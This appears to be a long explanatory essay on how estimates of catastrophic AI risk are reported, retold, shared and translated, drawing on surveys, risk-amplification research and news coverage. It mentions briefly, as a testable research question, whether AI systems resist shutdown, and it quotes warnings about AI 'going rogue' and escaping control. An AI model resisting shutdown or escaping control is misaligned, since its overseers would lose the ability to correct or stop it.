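| "5 percent of researchers expect a catastrophe." | No, one of the eleven (9 percent) thinks it more likely than not |
| "Researchers say the chance is 5 percent." | Misleading, because only three gave that answer |

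If the most worried researcher's estimate rose from 70 to 100 percent, the mean would rise to nearly 19 percent while the median stayed the same. Readers therefore can't tell from the median how worried the most worried people are, or from the mean how many people are hardly worried. A reporter with room for one more figure could add the share of researchers whose estimates reach some threshold. In the invented group, five of the eleven gave at least 10 percent.

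The difference between "at least 10%" and "greater than 10%" also matters. Grace and colleagues write in one passage that 51 percent of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance on the control question, but in their abstract they write "at least". The abstract must be right, because the median answer was 10 percent, and it would have been higher if more than half of respondents had answered above 10 percent. Pillay (2024) overstated the agreement among researchers by writing in Time that they "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research, when 70 percent of those surveyed wanted society to prioritise it more.

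### The current figures

The latest results come from a survey round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

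The median answer to the general question was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people gave a mean answer of 18.2 percent. Of them, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported the result in Czech with matching figures.

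The 2023 claim is now nearly right. It is accurate to write that about half of the AI researchers who answered in December 2024 gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's summary includes the loss of power, which Harris and Tegmark left out.

The median on the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent, but "Researchers' fears have doubled" would be a poor headline. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5 and 10, and a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean rose by only about two points. When the three questions from 2023 are combined, about 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, compared with 51 percent a year later.

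The figures were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the Hugging Face hack. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. Portfolio also mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can think a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation.

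*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of respondents to a survey published in November favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, and another 34 percent preferred faster progress. These figures measure opinions about the pace of development, not the probability of catastrophe. The two surveys also differ in sample and wording as well as date, so comparing them does not show that researchers changed their minds.

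### What a personal probability means

People in the field call an individual's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. It expresses how strongly that person believes a catastrophe will happen. A weather forecaster's "10 percent chance of rain" also expresses a belief, but anyone can check whether it rained on about one in ten of the days for which she gave that forecast. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way. If extinction does not happen, that outcome is consistent with both a 1 percent estimate and a 50 percent estimate, and if it does happen, nobody will be left to compare them.

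Heidy Khlaaf, whose objection to unquantified talk of extinction came up earlier, thinks this puts such claims outside science. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Her objection applies most strongly to the final probability. Researchers can still test some steps in the argument, such as whether AI systems resist shutdown, and check whether someone's probabilities are consistent with one another. They can also grade the same forecasters on nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, collects measurable predictions about AI and scores their accuracy over time, according to a Bloomberg article retold by the Greek news site Insider.gr. A good record on next year's benchmarks is some reason to listen to a forecaster, though it may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

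The same problem weakens the popular comparison of AI to an aeroplane that half its engineers say has a 10 percent chance of crashing. Sundin objected in 2023 that AI researchers had neither the plane nor a blueprint. Today's systems are far more capable, but nobody has data on how often they cause catastrophes.

A personal probability can nevertheless tell the public something, provided that readers learn four things about it.

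Readers first need to know which outcome a probability refers to. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* places two 10 percent estimates near each other, one from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and one from an MIT AI Risk Initiative survey of more than 270 experts. Hinton's was for the death of all humans, while the survey's was for more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, apparently covering the same survey, gives a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone. The chance of catastrophe from one cause cannot be higher than the chance from all causes together, so the two articles must be reporting answers to different questions, or one of them has left out a condition.

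Readers also need to know what period a probability covers. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time horizon, and 50 percent by 2030 would be a very different claim from 50 percent eventually. The period can also change within an article. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade", but the text gives the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years.

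The conditions attached to an estimate can matter even more. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A reader might accept this but think there is only a 40 percent chance that governments and companies will fail to act. The reader's estimate of the total risk would then be 28 percent (0.4 times 0.7), plus the risk from scenarios in which they do act. The summary "OpenAI researcher says 70 percent chance of extinction" omits the condition, which people could change.

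Finally, readers need to know whose estimate they are reading and what that person does for a living. The wording of an interview can make it unclear whose estimate it is. NDTV attributes the 10 percent to Hinton but quotes him as saying "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me", which sounds more like agreement with someone else's figure. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10 percent and called it absurdly high, according to SMARTmania. He was interviewed for a series by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found participants through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

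### How far apart the estimates are

With these details restored, some of the published estimates look like this:

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | About 5%, later more than 10% |
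| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | Median 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Three years | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Grace and colleagues cite the estimates that superforecasters and AI experts gave in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams's figure is more than 180 times the superforecasters' figure, but the two estimates are for different questions. Part of the gap comes from the condition, and part from the four years of AI progress between the estimates.

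Much of the disagreement remains even when experts answer the same question. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90 percent of answers to the general question ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

The choice of respondents can move the result just as far. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard to nearly the same question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent band. People who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be worried already, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may also have affected the answers. A headline saying that "Harvard" estimates a 50 percent risk would have been badly wrong.

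Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may not learn that experts disagree. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks these answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written, including published surveys. He warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. If journalists report the answers as a new opinion on the risk, they will in effect be counting the same surveys twice.

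### Words, ranges and consensus

Many experts avoid numbers. When Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" in Chivers's article, one reader could have taken him to mean 2 percent and another 40 percent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, and "unlikely" means at most 33 percent.

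Readers do not reliably follow such definitions. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. Participants' answers were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the words, the answers moved closer to the official meanings. This pattern held across 17 languages.

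If readers take "very unlikely" to mean a probability higher than 5 percent, a writer who replaces "5 percent" with that phrase to sound calm could leave them with a higher estimate than the number would have. Giving both is safer. AI researchers have no agreed scale for such terms, so if a source says only "meaningful risk", a reporter should quote the words and ask for a number rather than supply one.

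In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues described earlier, numerical ranges did little harm to trust, while a vague verbal statement that a figure was uncertain reduced it somewhat more. The topics included quantities such as the number of unemployed people, which have a true value that statisticians can estimate. A range of 0 to 70 percent for an AI catastrophe instead records a disagreement between people. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that audiences tended to react worse to disagreement among experts than to error ranges. Communicators who report the disagreement honestly may therefore lose some credibility, despite the results for numerical ranges.

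Where experts agree, telling people so avoids that drawback. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told participants that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The message corrected participants' underestimates of the agreement. It also slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but not their support for public action.

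"Half of AI researchers" describes a divided field, though it sounds like a message of this kind. The same surveys would support a reassuring slogan. Sundin added up the average probabilities for the two good outcomes in 2022 and proposed, as a parody, "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise". In 2023, 55 percent of those asked told AI Impacts that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. An advocate on either side could quote only the results that help their case without saying anything false.

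Writers can show how divided researchers are by adding one sentence. Of the researchers who answered in December 2024, about half gave less than a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, a quarter gave between 10 and 25 percent, and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. They came closest to agreement on what to do, with 72 percent wanting more AI safety research.

### When the probability changes

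Astronomers have more practice at reporting a small and changing chance of disaster. Since 1999 they have used the Torino scale, which combines the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth and the energy of the impact into a whole number from 0 to 10. Level 0 means the risk is negligible, and levels 8 to 10 mean a collision is certain.

A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. When that chance passed 1 percent in late January 2025, the asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. Within a week it had fallen below 0.01 percent, and the asteroid was back at level 0.

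The calculation was working as it should, even though the result looks like a false alarm. Early observations leave a wide band of places where an asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. If the band is as wide as 100 Earths and the asteroid could be anywhere in it, the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. If better observations narrow the band to about 33 Earths and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3 percent. When the band shrinks further and the Earth falls outside it, the chance drops to almost nothing. The official description of level 3 includes a warning to the public that new observations will most likely move the object to level 0.

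People who report AI forecasts could borrow several of these habits. They could date each estimate, put the previous one beside it, explain why it changed and mention what might change it next. If every article had done this, there would have been less confusion over whether *AI 2027* had been "postponed".

A Torino scale for AI would be much harder to justify. Astronomers calculate impact probabilities from measured positions and well-tested physics, so separate teams get similar results. For example, the European Space Agency's estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked at 2.8 percent, close to NASA's. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI, and experts' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred. Nobody can promise that further observations will resolve the uncertainty by a known date, either. A warning about AI may also change the probability by changing what companies and governments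 do, whereas debate about an asteroid does not alter its course. An official number from 0 to 10 would hide these problems, and the public would need to know whose judgement it reflected.

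## What retelling and link sharing do to a message

A carefully worded estimate can lose its date, its conditions or its author's name as soon as someone repeats it. Its tone can also change, which can leave people far from the source more worried or less worried than those who read the original. Researchers have studied both kinds of change in messages about other hazards, mostly chemicals and nuclear power.

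### The social amplification of risk

In the 1980s, risk researchers wanted to know why hazards that experts considered minor sometimes caused enormous public concern. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, gave the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought the radiation would probably kill nobody, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and brought stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. Their explanation was the social amplification of risk, the process by which people and institutions that pass on a risk message raise or lower the perceived risk. It runs roughly as follows:

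1. An accident, a discovery or a published report tells people something about a hazard.
2. Scientists, public agencies, news media, campaign groups and friends pass it on. Each of these "amplification stations" selects part of what it received, interprets it, attaches its own values and sends out a new version.
3. The people who hear these versions respond, for example by ignoring the hazard, avoiding it or protesting.
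4. Their responses have secondary effects, such as lost sales, new regulations or less trust in institutions. News of those effects can start the process again.

Secondary effects can reach people who had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland found bacteria in its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese and ordered 200 tons burned, rival French producers were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, fell by more than 25 percent.

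A person or news outlet that passes on a message can amplify a risk without saying anything false. Kasperson and colleagues thought that a large volume of coverage could do this, as could public disputes between experts. They also noted that people tend to believe a statement more when they hear it repeatedly, especially from different sources. Harris, Tegmark and Harari may have sounded like three sources when they publicly made the "half of AI researchers" claim, but they were all repeating one survey.

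An event can also worry people because of what it seems to reveal. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor suggests that worse could follow. By this reasoning, the Hugging Face hack could worry people more than its direct damage justifies. Kasperson and colleagues also list resignations by officials "in conscience", which suggest to the public that managers are hiding something. A researcher who quits an AI company with a warning may have the same effect, whatever the warning is about.

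The same process can also make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues noted that the public showed little interest in indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, though all three are well-documented causes of death. Two experiments in which people exchanged "safe" and "danger" signals with their neighbours in a network suggest how this can happen. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* found that safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the danger was real. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports that when a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further in the first round, but true warnings spread further in later ones. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so the first-round result may be more relevant, though a game with two signals leaves out most of what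 people argue about.

Critics complain that the framework predicts little. Because it allows stations to raise or lower a risk, it can accommodate almost any public reaction after the fact. It can describe both the fall in attention to catastrophic AI risk before March 2026 and the recovery in July, but it would not have predicted either. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called the framework "fledgling" and left its predictive power to "the test of time".

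Early evidence gave the social amplification framework some support. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic effects and was systematically related to the hazards' characteristics. But 27 years after the framework appeared, researchers who used it still described its testing as limited.

Kasperson and colleagues also denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. That makes it hard to say when a risk has been amplified too much. Retellings are easier to judge, because anyone can compare them with the source.

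### Chains of people

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran an experiment similar to the children's game of telephone. They set up 15 chains of up to ten people to talk about triclosan, an antibacterial agent that almost none of the participants had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan's benefits and suspected harms, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The discussions had no time limit.

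The researchers identified and tracked 61 pieces of information across all the conversations, most of which disappeared. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces. Thirteen of these reached the second position and three reached the end, all three distorted. People in that chain also introduced seven new pieces, and two of those lasted to the end. Across the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, each piece had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing at each step.

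The chains also became less alike as the retelling went on, although they all began with the same articles. On average, 53 percent of what one chain mentioned at the first position was missing from another, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87 percent. One chain focused on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and a third on environmental damage.

Participants passed on attitudes to triclosan better than facts about it. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. According to curves fitted to the data, the number of reassuring statements fell to about 11 percent of its starting level by the tenth position in the chain, and the number of alarming ones to about 24 percent. Participants who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to make the message more alarming when they retold it, although this relationship was weak. Listeners shifted their opinions towards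 the tone of the message they received.

The researchers built a simulation from these two habits. Each simulated person hears a mixture of positive and negative statements and shifts their opinion part of the way towards it. If the influence is one half, someone whose concern stands at 40 out of 100, and who hears a message that is 80 percent negative, moves to 60. That person then passes on the message with slight changes that tend to fit their opinion. In a chain of worried people, a balanced message soon became alarming. After 50 retellings, most messages were either strongly negative or strongly positive, and the original message had little effect on anyone's opinion. Even in a neutral group, a neutral message could become negative or positive because small random changes built up.

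The study doesn't show that retelling always makes a risk sound worse, because the participants were not neutral to begin with. Their average concern about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general was about 65 out of 100. If the simulation is right, a group that started out unworried would have made triclosan sound safer.

A follow-up study of a single retelling complicates the picture further. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, had people read articles about triclosan and write a message informing someone else. Here is how the messages from the unstressed group compare with the articles:

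| Kind of statement | In the articles | In the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55% | 44% |
| Negative | 36% | 43% |
| Positive | 9% | 13% |

The messages were more opinionated than the articles but not more one-sided. Negative statements outnumbered positive ones by four to one in the articles and by a little over three to one in the messages. The messages mainly lost neutral material, which probably included most of the dates, definitions and sources.

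Other participants had to speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience before reading. Their concern then rose by about 11 points, compared with 23 in the unstressed group, and their messages were less negative. But people who reported feeling more stressed were more concerned and wrote more alarming messages.

### Dread, and a second look at the source

Psychologists call hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic "dread risks". In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether retelling affects messages about these risks differently. They set up seven chains of people who passed along messages about nuclear energy, and seven about food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read four texts with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person.

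In the nuclear chains, 74 percent of statements were negative, compared with 65 percent in the food chains. The negative share rose along the nuclear chains but showed no clear trend along the food chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that messages about dreaded risks turn negative more quickly. Their data support this less firmly than they suggest, because a direct test found no significant difference between the two topics in how the share changed along the chain. The data better support the claim that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall.

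Their other result matters more for correcting a distorted story. At the sixth position, they split each chain into two branches. In one, the sixth person saw only the previous message, as usual. In the other, the sixth person also read the four original texts. Reading the originals cut the proportion of distorted statements from 61 to 20 percent and brought in a lot of new content, but it did not make the messages significantly less negative. With only 14 chains, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, it gives little reason to think that people who have absorbed a frightening version will recover the original balance just by reading the source.

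People who already knew more about the topic passed on fewer negative statements and changed their opinions less. Background knowledge may therefore protect people better than a later correction does, but the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so knowledgeable people could differ in other ways.

Neither chain experiment was about AI. The researchers did not track the qualifiers that matter most in AI forecasts, such as who made an estimate and what period it covers. They also started the chains with material on both benefits and harms, whereas a warning about AI may cover only the harms. Human extinction is a clear example of a dread risk, but some people find the idea far-fetched, and a chain of sceptics might turn a sober warning into a joke about killer robots.

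### How quickly qualifiers can disappear

Small losses compound each time a message is retold. Marcus Williams's reported estimate of a 70 percent chance of extinction has three qualifiers: it is his own, it covers three years, and it assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each qualifier has a 0.8 probability of surviving each retelling, independently of the others. The probability that all three survive is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, after one retelling and 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.13, after three.

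| Number of retellings | A particular qualifier survives | All three survive | None survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 51% | 1% |
| 2 | 64% | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 51% | 13% | 12% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% | 30% |

After three retellings, about three-quarters of the versions would keep only one or two of the qualifiers. These versions may mislead people more than a bare "AI will kill us all" because they still look careful. For example, "Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years" includes a name and a time frame but no sign that a condition is missing.

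Real chains break nearly every assumption here. Qualifiers often share a clause, so people keep or drop them together. If all three were always kept or dropped together, they would survive three retellings with a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.13. The survival rate also varies from person to person, and a specialist will keep more than someone writing a headline. It varies along the chain too. In the triclosan chains, it was close to 0.8 in the later part but much lower at the start. In the typical chain described above, 13 of 30 pieces survived the first step. At that rate, three independent qualifiers would all survive a single retelling with a probability of only about 0.08.

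Qualifiers can also change without disappearing, as when "by 2070" becomes "within decades" and then "soon". A careful reader may restore them by looking up the source. People also rarely hear a claim through a single chain of retellers. They may see five versions in a day and use each to fill in what the others lack. But if a version without qualifiers is more exciting, more people may share it, so the version most people see could be worse than the average retelling. The calculation therefore can't predict how many qualifiers an actual claim will lose. It does show why a message can arrive badly distorted even though everyone who passed it on was fairly careful. This is one reason some advocates favour the "fidelity model", which means spreading complex ideas only through channels that preserve their detail.

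### Sharing without clicking

A link could solve much of this problem if people opened it and retold the message from the source. If everyone in a chain did this with Williams's estimate, all three qualifiers would survive in 51 percent of versions, however long the chain was. However, most people who shared links on Facebook did not open them.

According to Penn State, a team led by its researcher S. Shyam Sundar analysed more than 35 million links that Facebook users in the United States had shared widely between 2017 and 2020. About 75 percent of the shares came from users who had not clicked on the link first. Users shared political content without clicking more often than neutral content, and more often still when it matched their own politics. Fact-checkers had judged 2,969 of the links false, and users had shared these more than 41 million times without clicking.

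The 75 percent refers to shares, not people, so a minority who share constantly could account for a large part of it. Even a researcher describing her own team's result can change its meaning in a short retelling. The study's second author, Eugene Cho Snyder, blurs the distinction between shares and people in the New Jersey Institute of Technology article *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*. She says many may assume users check political news before they share it, then adds, "This study suggests 75% don't."

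The data have other limits. Facebook supplied totals for groups of users and added random noise to protect their privacy, so nobody could track individuals. Snyder explains that the team analysed links with more than 2,395 shares, where the noise mattered less. A specialist's post about AI safety might never be shared that often, and its readers may behave differently. Snyder also notes that some people may have studied an item in other ways before sharing it. Dolan (2024), in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, adds that others could have been resharing something familiar, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds on other platforms.

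The study also measured what sharers did, not how their posts affected the people who saw them. Share counts are only a rough guide to how many people saw a post. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) examined 130,448 widely shared links from 2017 to 2022 and found that shares predicted views less well when the audience was strongly partisan. For the same number of shares, sources with higher credibility scores received substantially more views, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who links to careful reporting.

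Someone who shares a link without opening it can judge it only by the headline, the preview and whatever a previous sharer wrote. Anyone who shared the Daily Mail's 2023 article this way passed on its claim that the threat from AI was "as bad as nuclear war", although checking the original one-sentence statement would have taken seconds.

### What a good link can do

Even occasional checking of the source helps preserve qualifiers. In the example of three retellings of Williams's estimate, if the second and third people each have a 25 percent chance of opening the link and working from the source, the probability that all three qualifiers survive rises from 13 to about 25 percent. This is another illustration, not a prediction, since people who open the link may still read carelessly.

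A link cannot correct a misleading caption for people who never open it. It can also make the caption more convincing, because a link looks like evidence. Someone who writes "30,000 experts want to pause AI" above a link to the 2023 letter seems to have documented the claim, even though anyone could sign the letter. If the results of the experiment with nuclear energy and food additives apply here, some people who do open the link will get the facts right but still feel the way the caption made them feel.

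The caption on a shared link should be accurate on its own. "Half of AI researchers fear extinction" omits the survey's date, its 10 percent threshold and its mention of lost human power. A caption that includes these details will give someone who reads nothing else roughly the right belief.

The choice of link matters as well. A link to a news article about a report sends readers to another retelling, and they may have to click several more times to reach the original, if the article links to it at all. Linking to the primary source avoids this. (Academic citations are supposed to do the same job, but they can form chains of their own.)

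A link to the front page of a long document is little better than no link, because few people will search hundreds of pages to check one sentence. The writer should give a page number or link directly to the passage. The 2022 AI Impacts survey, for example, included three similar questions, and a reader needs the exact wording to tell which one produced the figure.

Web pages also change. Someone who followed a link to *AI 2027* before November 2025 would not have found the note about the modal year. A critic who quoted the first version could look careless to anyone who checked later. Forecasting websites change more often, and the number on the page may be different the following week. Writers can link to a dated archived copy and to the current version, so that readers can see whether its claims have changed.

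Sundar thinks platforms could help by making people confirm they have read an article before sharing it. That might slow careless sharing, but people could confirm without reading, and he accepts that it would not stop deliberate misinformation.

### When an AI summary replaces the page

Many people now read an AI-written summary in a search engine or chatbot instead of opening the page behind it. The Facebook data end in 2020, before such summaries were common, so they don't cover how the summaries have changed people's habits. A summary has room for more qualifiers than a headline, and a reader can ask for any that are missing. But it is still a retelling, and someone who pastes it into a post is retelling the message again.

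Kauk found that language models' estimates of the risk vary far less than researchers' do, which is one reason to be cautious about the models' summaries. But he asked the models for their own estimates, not for summaries of a document, so his results do not measure how often summaries drop a date or a condition.

AI summaries may also make omissions harder to notice. In the triclosan experiment, different chains lost different facts, so two people who compared their versions might have noticed the gaps. If millions of people ask the same few systems about the same report, their summaries may all omit the same qualifier, and they would have to check the report itself to find it because comparing summaries would not reveal the gap.

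## Translating the arguments into other languages

Arguments about catastrophic AI risk can change in translation, even though translators are supposed to keep everything in the original. Some of the main English terms have no exact match in other languages, and a small change to a verb can turn a possibility into a prediction. Readers who know no English are unlikely to notice these changes because they can't check the original.

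### Terms that translate badly

English is one of the few languages that separate safety from security, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Safety means preventing harm in general, as with aircraft, while security often implies an attacker. Chinese uses *ānquán* (安全) for both, German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*. But these words are not interchangeable with one another. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistic comparison that distinguishes two senses of the Chinese word, found larger differences between the languages than many people would expect.

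The Chinese word *ānquán* can mean "safety" or "security", and translators have chosen differently. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) describes a Chinese white paper as being about AI "security". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "safety" for the more than 30 risks in a later Chinese standard for generative AI. These risks include algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, but the standard also has guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI. An English reader who sees "China adopts AI safety standard" may imagine rules against loss of control and not realise that some of the rules concern censorship.

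It would also be wrong to assume that *ānquán* always means censorship. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a Chinese network whose leading experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts development (发展) before safety (安全), so Chinese and foreign readers may get different impressions of its priorities.

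"Alignment", "existential" and "agent" have everyday equivalents that can mislead. Examples appear in Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, in news reports on the Greek site Newsit and the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, and in a post by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018):

| English | Translation | Source | What else it may suggest |
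|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Chinese: AI对齐 | Murphy | Lining up text on a page |
| Alignment | Greek: ευθυγράμμιση | Newsit | Straightening a car's wheels |
| Existential risk | Chinese: 生存危机 | Todd | A computer game, 生化危机 |
| Existential risk | Greek: υπαρξιακός κίνδυνος | Newsit | A personal crisis about the meaning of life |
| AI agents | Spanish: agentes de IA | Formosa Deportiva | Police officers |

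Another problem with the Chinese term for existential risk is that it literally means "survival crisis", and a crisis has usually already begun, whereas a risk may never happen. The term 生存风险 ("survival risk") avoids this. Where no better term exists, a short explanation can help, like the one Newsit gives for "alignment" in the same sentence.

Translators need to take as much care with verbs as with nouns. In German, only two dots distinguish *könnte* ("could" or "might") from *konnte* ("was able to"). In Spanish, *podría* means "could" and *podrá* means "will be able to". German also has verb forms for reported speech, so a newspaper can use *werde* to show that it is reporting someone else's claim that AI will kill everyone. A translator who writes "AI will kill everyone" in English without adding "she said" turns that claim into the newspaper's own prediction.

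Even a correct translation of "might" leaves room for misunderstanding. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the consequences were more severe. In other experiments, people took such phrases to mean a lower probability for rare events than for common ones. Human extinction is both severe and unprecedented, so it is hard to know which effect would be stronger. If the source gives a number, the translator should keep it beside the words. Doing so helped readers in the 24-country study of climate phrases described earlier.

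### The September 2026 warnings in Spanish and Greek

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) quoted him, and Formosa Deportiva ran the article in Spanish. The Spanish version appears to be machine-translated, since it includes a translation of the prompt to download the Fox News app.

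It handled the modal verbs well. Coxon's warnings that AI "could" kill us all, use bioweapons and mean "lights out" for humanity all have *podría* or *podrían* in Spanish. The mistakes are elsewhere:

| Fox News | Formosa Deportiva | What the Spanish means |
|---|---|---|
| dastardly dangers | peligros cobardes | cowardly dangers |
| adept at sound bites | experto en fragmentos de sonido | an expert in fragments of sound |
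| doomsayers | pesimistas | pessimists |
| going rogue | se vuelven deshonestas | become dishonest |
| by the end of the decade | hacia el final de la década | towards the end of the decade |

"Cowardly dangers" is fairly harmless because readers can see that something has gone wrong. "Become dishonest" is worse because it makes sense, so a Spanish reader would picture AI systems that lie, when the English referred to systems that escape control. The last mistake changes "by the end of the decade" to "towards the end". In September 2026, the original wording included the following year, but the translation suggests 2029 or 2030.

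Newsit, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, got the deadline right in Greek. It attributed the belief to Coxon's former colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic, a narrower group than "the people building AI". It also used *μπορεί να*, which can mean "may" or "can".

The article's opening words lost far more. They are an unattributed quotation, "Η AI θα μπορούσε να σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους" ("AI could kill all humans"). It closely matches a statement by a senior Anthropic employee in an English Wired article, which is quoted in Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026). The employee introduced the claim with "We really do earnestly believe" and personally estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. If that was the source, the Greek translation has no errors, but editing removed the speaker, the estimate and the period.

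One Spanish article cannot show how often machine translation preserves hedges, and there seems to be little published evidence on current systems. *ACES* (2022) contains examples in which German *könnte* is mistranslated as "will" instead of "might". But researchers inserted those errors by hand to test whether automatic measures of translation quality would detect them, so the examples don't show how often translation systems make the mistake.

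Many people now translate with language models, which may use words of uncertainty differently from people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered science questions, "almost certain" had a mean probability of 0.68, lower than the 0.71 for "I think". This is a reason to check a model's hedges, though answering questions is a different task from translating, and newer models may do better.

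### Keeping the qualifiers

Publishers control the translation of books, and institutions often translate their own documents. Volunteers and small teams with grants do much of the rest. Professional translators don't obviously do better. *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (Rose and Waldmann, 2022) describes a small pilot in Portuguese that compared professional translators with bilingual members of the effective altruism movement. One assessor, who did not know who had produced which translation, rated the best work from each group about equally.

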